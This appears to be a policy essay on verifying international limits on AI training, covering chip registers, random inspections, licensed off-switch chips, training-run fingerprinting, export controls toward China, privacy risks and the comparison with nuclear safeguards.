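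Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that better algorithms are less of a worry because they also help the developers with the most chips, who stay ahead and can build defences against weaker models. This is a good argument if the aim is to supervise the most advanced models, but it doesn't help a treaty with a fixed ceiling, because law-abiding developers would have to stop at the ceiling while hidden ones caught up.

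Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. About 20 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days if slow internet links didn't delay them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, and that one system, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data only every 38 minutes. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a model of 72 billion weights over the internet. These models are far smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

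Barnett worries less about new factories, because a new chipmaking process usually takes decades to mature. He thinks governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. China's factories are the main exception, since they already make AI chips and answer to a government that has not agreed to any such scheme.

### Registers and inspections

A chip register would record each chip's identity and every change of owner, from the factory to the scrapyard. If a chip went missing, its last recorded owner would have to account for it. Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A treaty with China would need reports from Huawei and SMIC as well. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and take a census of existing chips. They would probably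 exempt gaming chips, because anyone buying enough of them for a large cluster would be conspicuous.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If they ask to see a random one in 1,000, and an owner has secretly moved n chips elsewhere, the chance that at least one missing chip is in the sample is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A random sample is practically certain to include at least one of the 32,000 chips in the example training run. For a run using 320 chips, the chance is only about 27 per cent, so a low treaty limit would require much larger samples or repeated visits. Sampling also can't detect chips that were never registered.

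To detect secret AI projects, governments would need informers and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six sources of evidence. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that had chosen loyal staff for a secret project.

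### A chip that needs a licence to keep working

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Physical inspections are currently deployable and chip registers are near-term. An off-switch inside the chip still requires research and development. The researcher James Petrie has published the most detailed design:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security blocks into the chip. Each controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and each holds a permanent copy of the licensing authority's public key.
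2. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, which gives the block an allowance of computing. The block uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the circuitry and the chip fails until a new licence arrives.

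Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari thinks each block may need more than 40,000 once engineers add protection against attackers who work out its secrets from its power use. Nobody has made such a chip or tested it against physical attack.

A smuggled chip of this kind would stop working once the authority refused to renew its licence. But the allowance limits only how much computing a chip does, so an owner with enough allowance to serve customers for a month could use it for training instead.

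Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence for inspectors to find, but he doesn't require the design to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could alter the circuits of one chip, but he considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. A back door added at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run.

### Checking the record of a training run

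Inspectors could instead ask developers to prove what their chips have been doing. Ansari puts this at the same stage of maturity as the off-switch. In a version proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit:

1. During training, software built into the chips regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and computes a short fingerprint of it. It stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
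2. The developer declares which data and training methods it used.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the declared run.
4. They repeat a short stretch of the training, from one saved copy to the next, on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. If the declaration is true, the result should match.

The inspectors then add up the verified work and see how much chip time is unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). It would have to be extremely accurate, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take up only 0.3 per cent of that. Power meters alone are unlikely to detect such a run. Ansari found no published study of how often power metering misidentifies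 other work as AI training.

The neutral cluster is also a problem because each side would fear that the other could use it to steal models. Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding this by grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. A group could then run models that answer users' questions but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. But in about seven and a half months, even one group of 128 H100s could train a model that the draft treaty's limit forbids.

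### The time needed to replace existing chips

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work began in early 2027, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments could impose the hardware because chipmaking is concentrated, and he expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave little time to spare.

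If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 6 per cent of it after four years. But millions of them could still be working, far more than a hidden project would need.

Adding devices to existing machines might be faster. One proposal is a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a case with the AI chip, that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs and can enforce agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the data centres.

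### Denying chips to China or reaching an agreement with it

Export controls could make a later agreement to restrain AI development easier, because they keep chips in fewer countries and so fewer governments would have to take part. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States could restrain frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while, if strong controls and good security preserved its lead. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Belfield would extend the controls into a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import advanced chips only if they followed international safety rules.

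The same controls give China a reason to build a supply chain that no American register covers. Ansari cites a game-theory study which found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while lax ones let smuggling continue. In 2024 Belfield replied that smuggling was fairly small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Later estimates of smuggling make his claim about its scale hard to defend, though self-sufficiency may still be years away.

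Belfield's plan also assumes that China wants the chips enough to accept inspections. But in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, even though China did not have to accept inspections to get them. Access to Nvidia chips therefore looks like a weak reward for the Chinese government, however much Chinese companies want them. Washington could offer chipmaking machines instead, but that would help China build more chip factories, and Barnett wants to keep their number small.

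An agreement would still be possible if China had a separate chip industry. If China signed, inspectors could visit SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two suppliers that distrust each other could each make a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would work only if both processors gave the same result. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor. They say this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

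The two aims conflict less over chipmaking equipment than over chips, because restricting equipment keeps the number of chip factories small, while banning chip sales mainly sends customers to Huawei. A government that wanted an agreement later would probably restrict equipment but let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres open to inspectors. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could replace bans on whole countries.

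### Privacy, abuse of power and American control

Monitoring could expose trade secrets, personal data and military work. Supporters reply that the checks can be narrow. Baker and colleagues would apply them only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would use methods that keep models and data confidential. The draft treaty's checks would be less narrow, because its limit of 16 H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would cover many university laboratories. Ansari accepts that complete privacy and complete verification are incompatible. Restrictions on research would intrude further, since officials might have to question scientists about their work.

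A register or off-switch could also help an oppressive government find and disable its opponents' computers, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals. One safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. But any one of them may then be able to block a justified shutdown, and Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative.

Other countries have good reason to fear American control in particular. A remote off-switch would let Washington disable chips that foreigners had already paid for, much as its June 2026 letter led Anthropic to cut off foreign customers. Shared control would reduce that danger, but the draft treaty's council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Belfield expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent a system that divides states into those that may have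 advanced chips and those that may not. He replies that the export controls already divide states this way, and that an agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to join the first group.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both need scarce equipment from a few suppliers, expensive buildings and a lot of electricity, and both have civilian and military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them, and a chip register would work in much the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to those inspections, which is the model for Belfield's agreement on chips. Cold War history suggests that rivals can accept inspections without trusting each other. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for years, so early arms-control agreements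 relied on satellites, but it later let American inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties.

The physical comparison between chips and enriched uranium is weaker. Chips don't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, as uranium does. A chip is also more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, because it can produce one model after another. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied any number of times. The computing needed for a given model also falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945.

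Governments also had more time to build the nuclear system. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its members didn't agree on the model for its current inspections until the early 1970s. If negotiations over chips took as long, they would end around 2040, after the latest date Ansari gives for losing the concentrated supply. The IAEA reports violations and leaves governments to respond, and it can't switch off a reactor itself. An agency for AI chips would probably have to work the same way.
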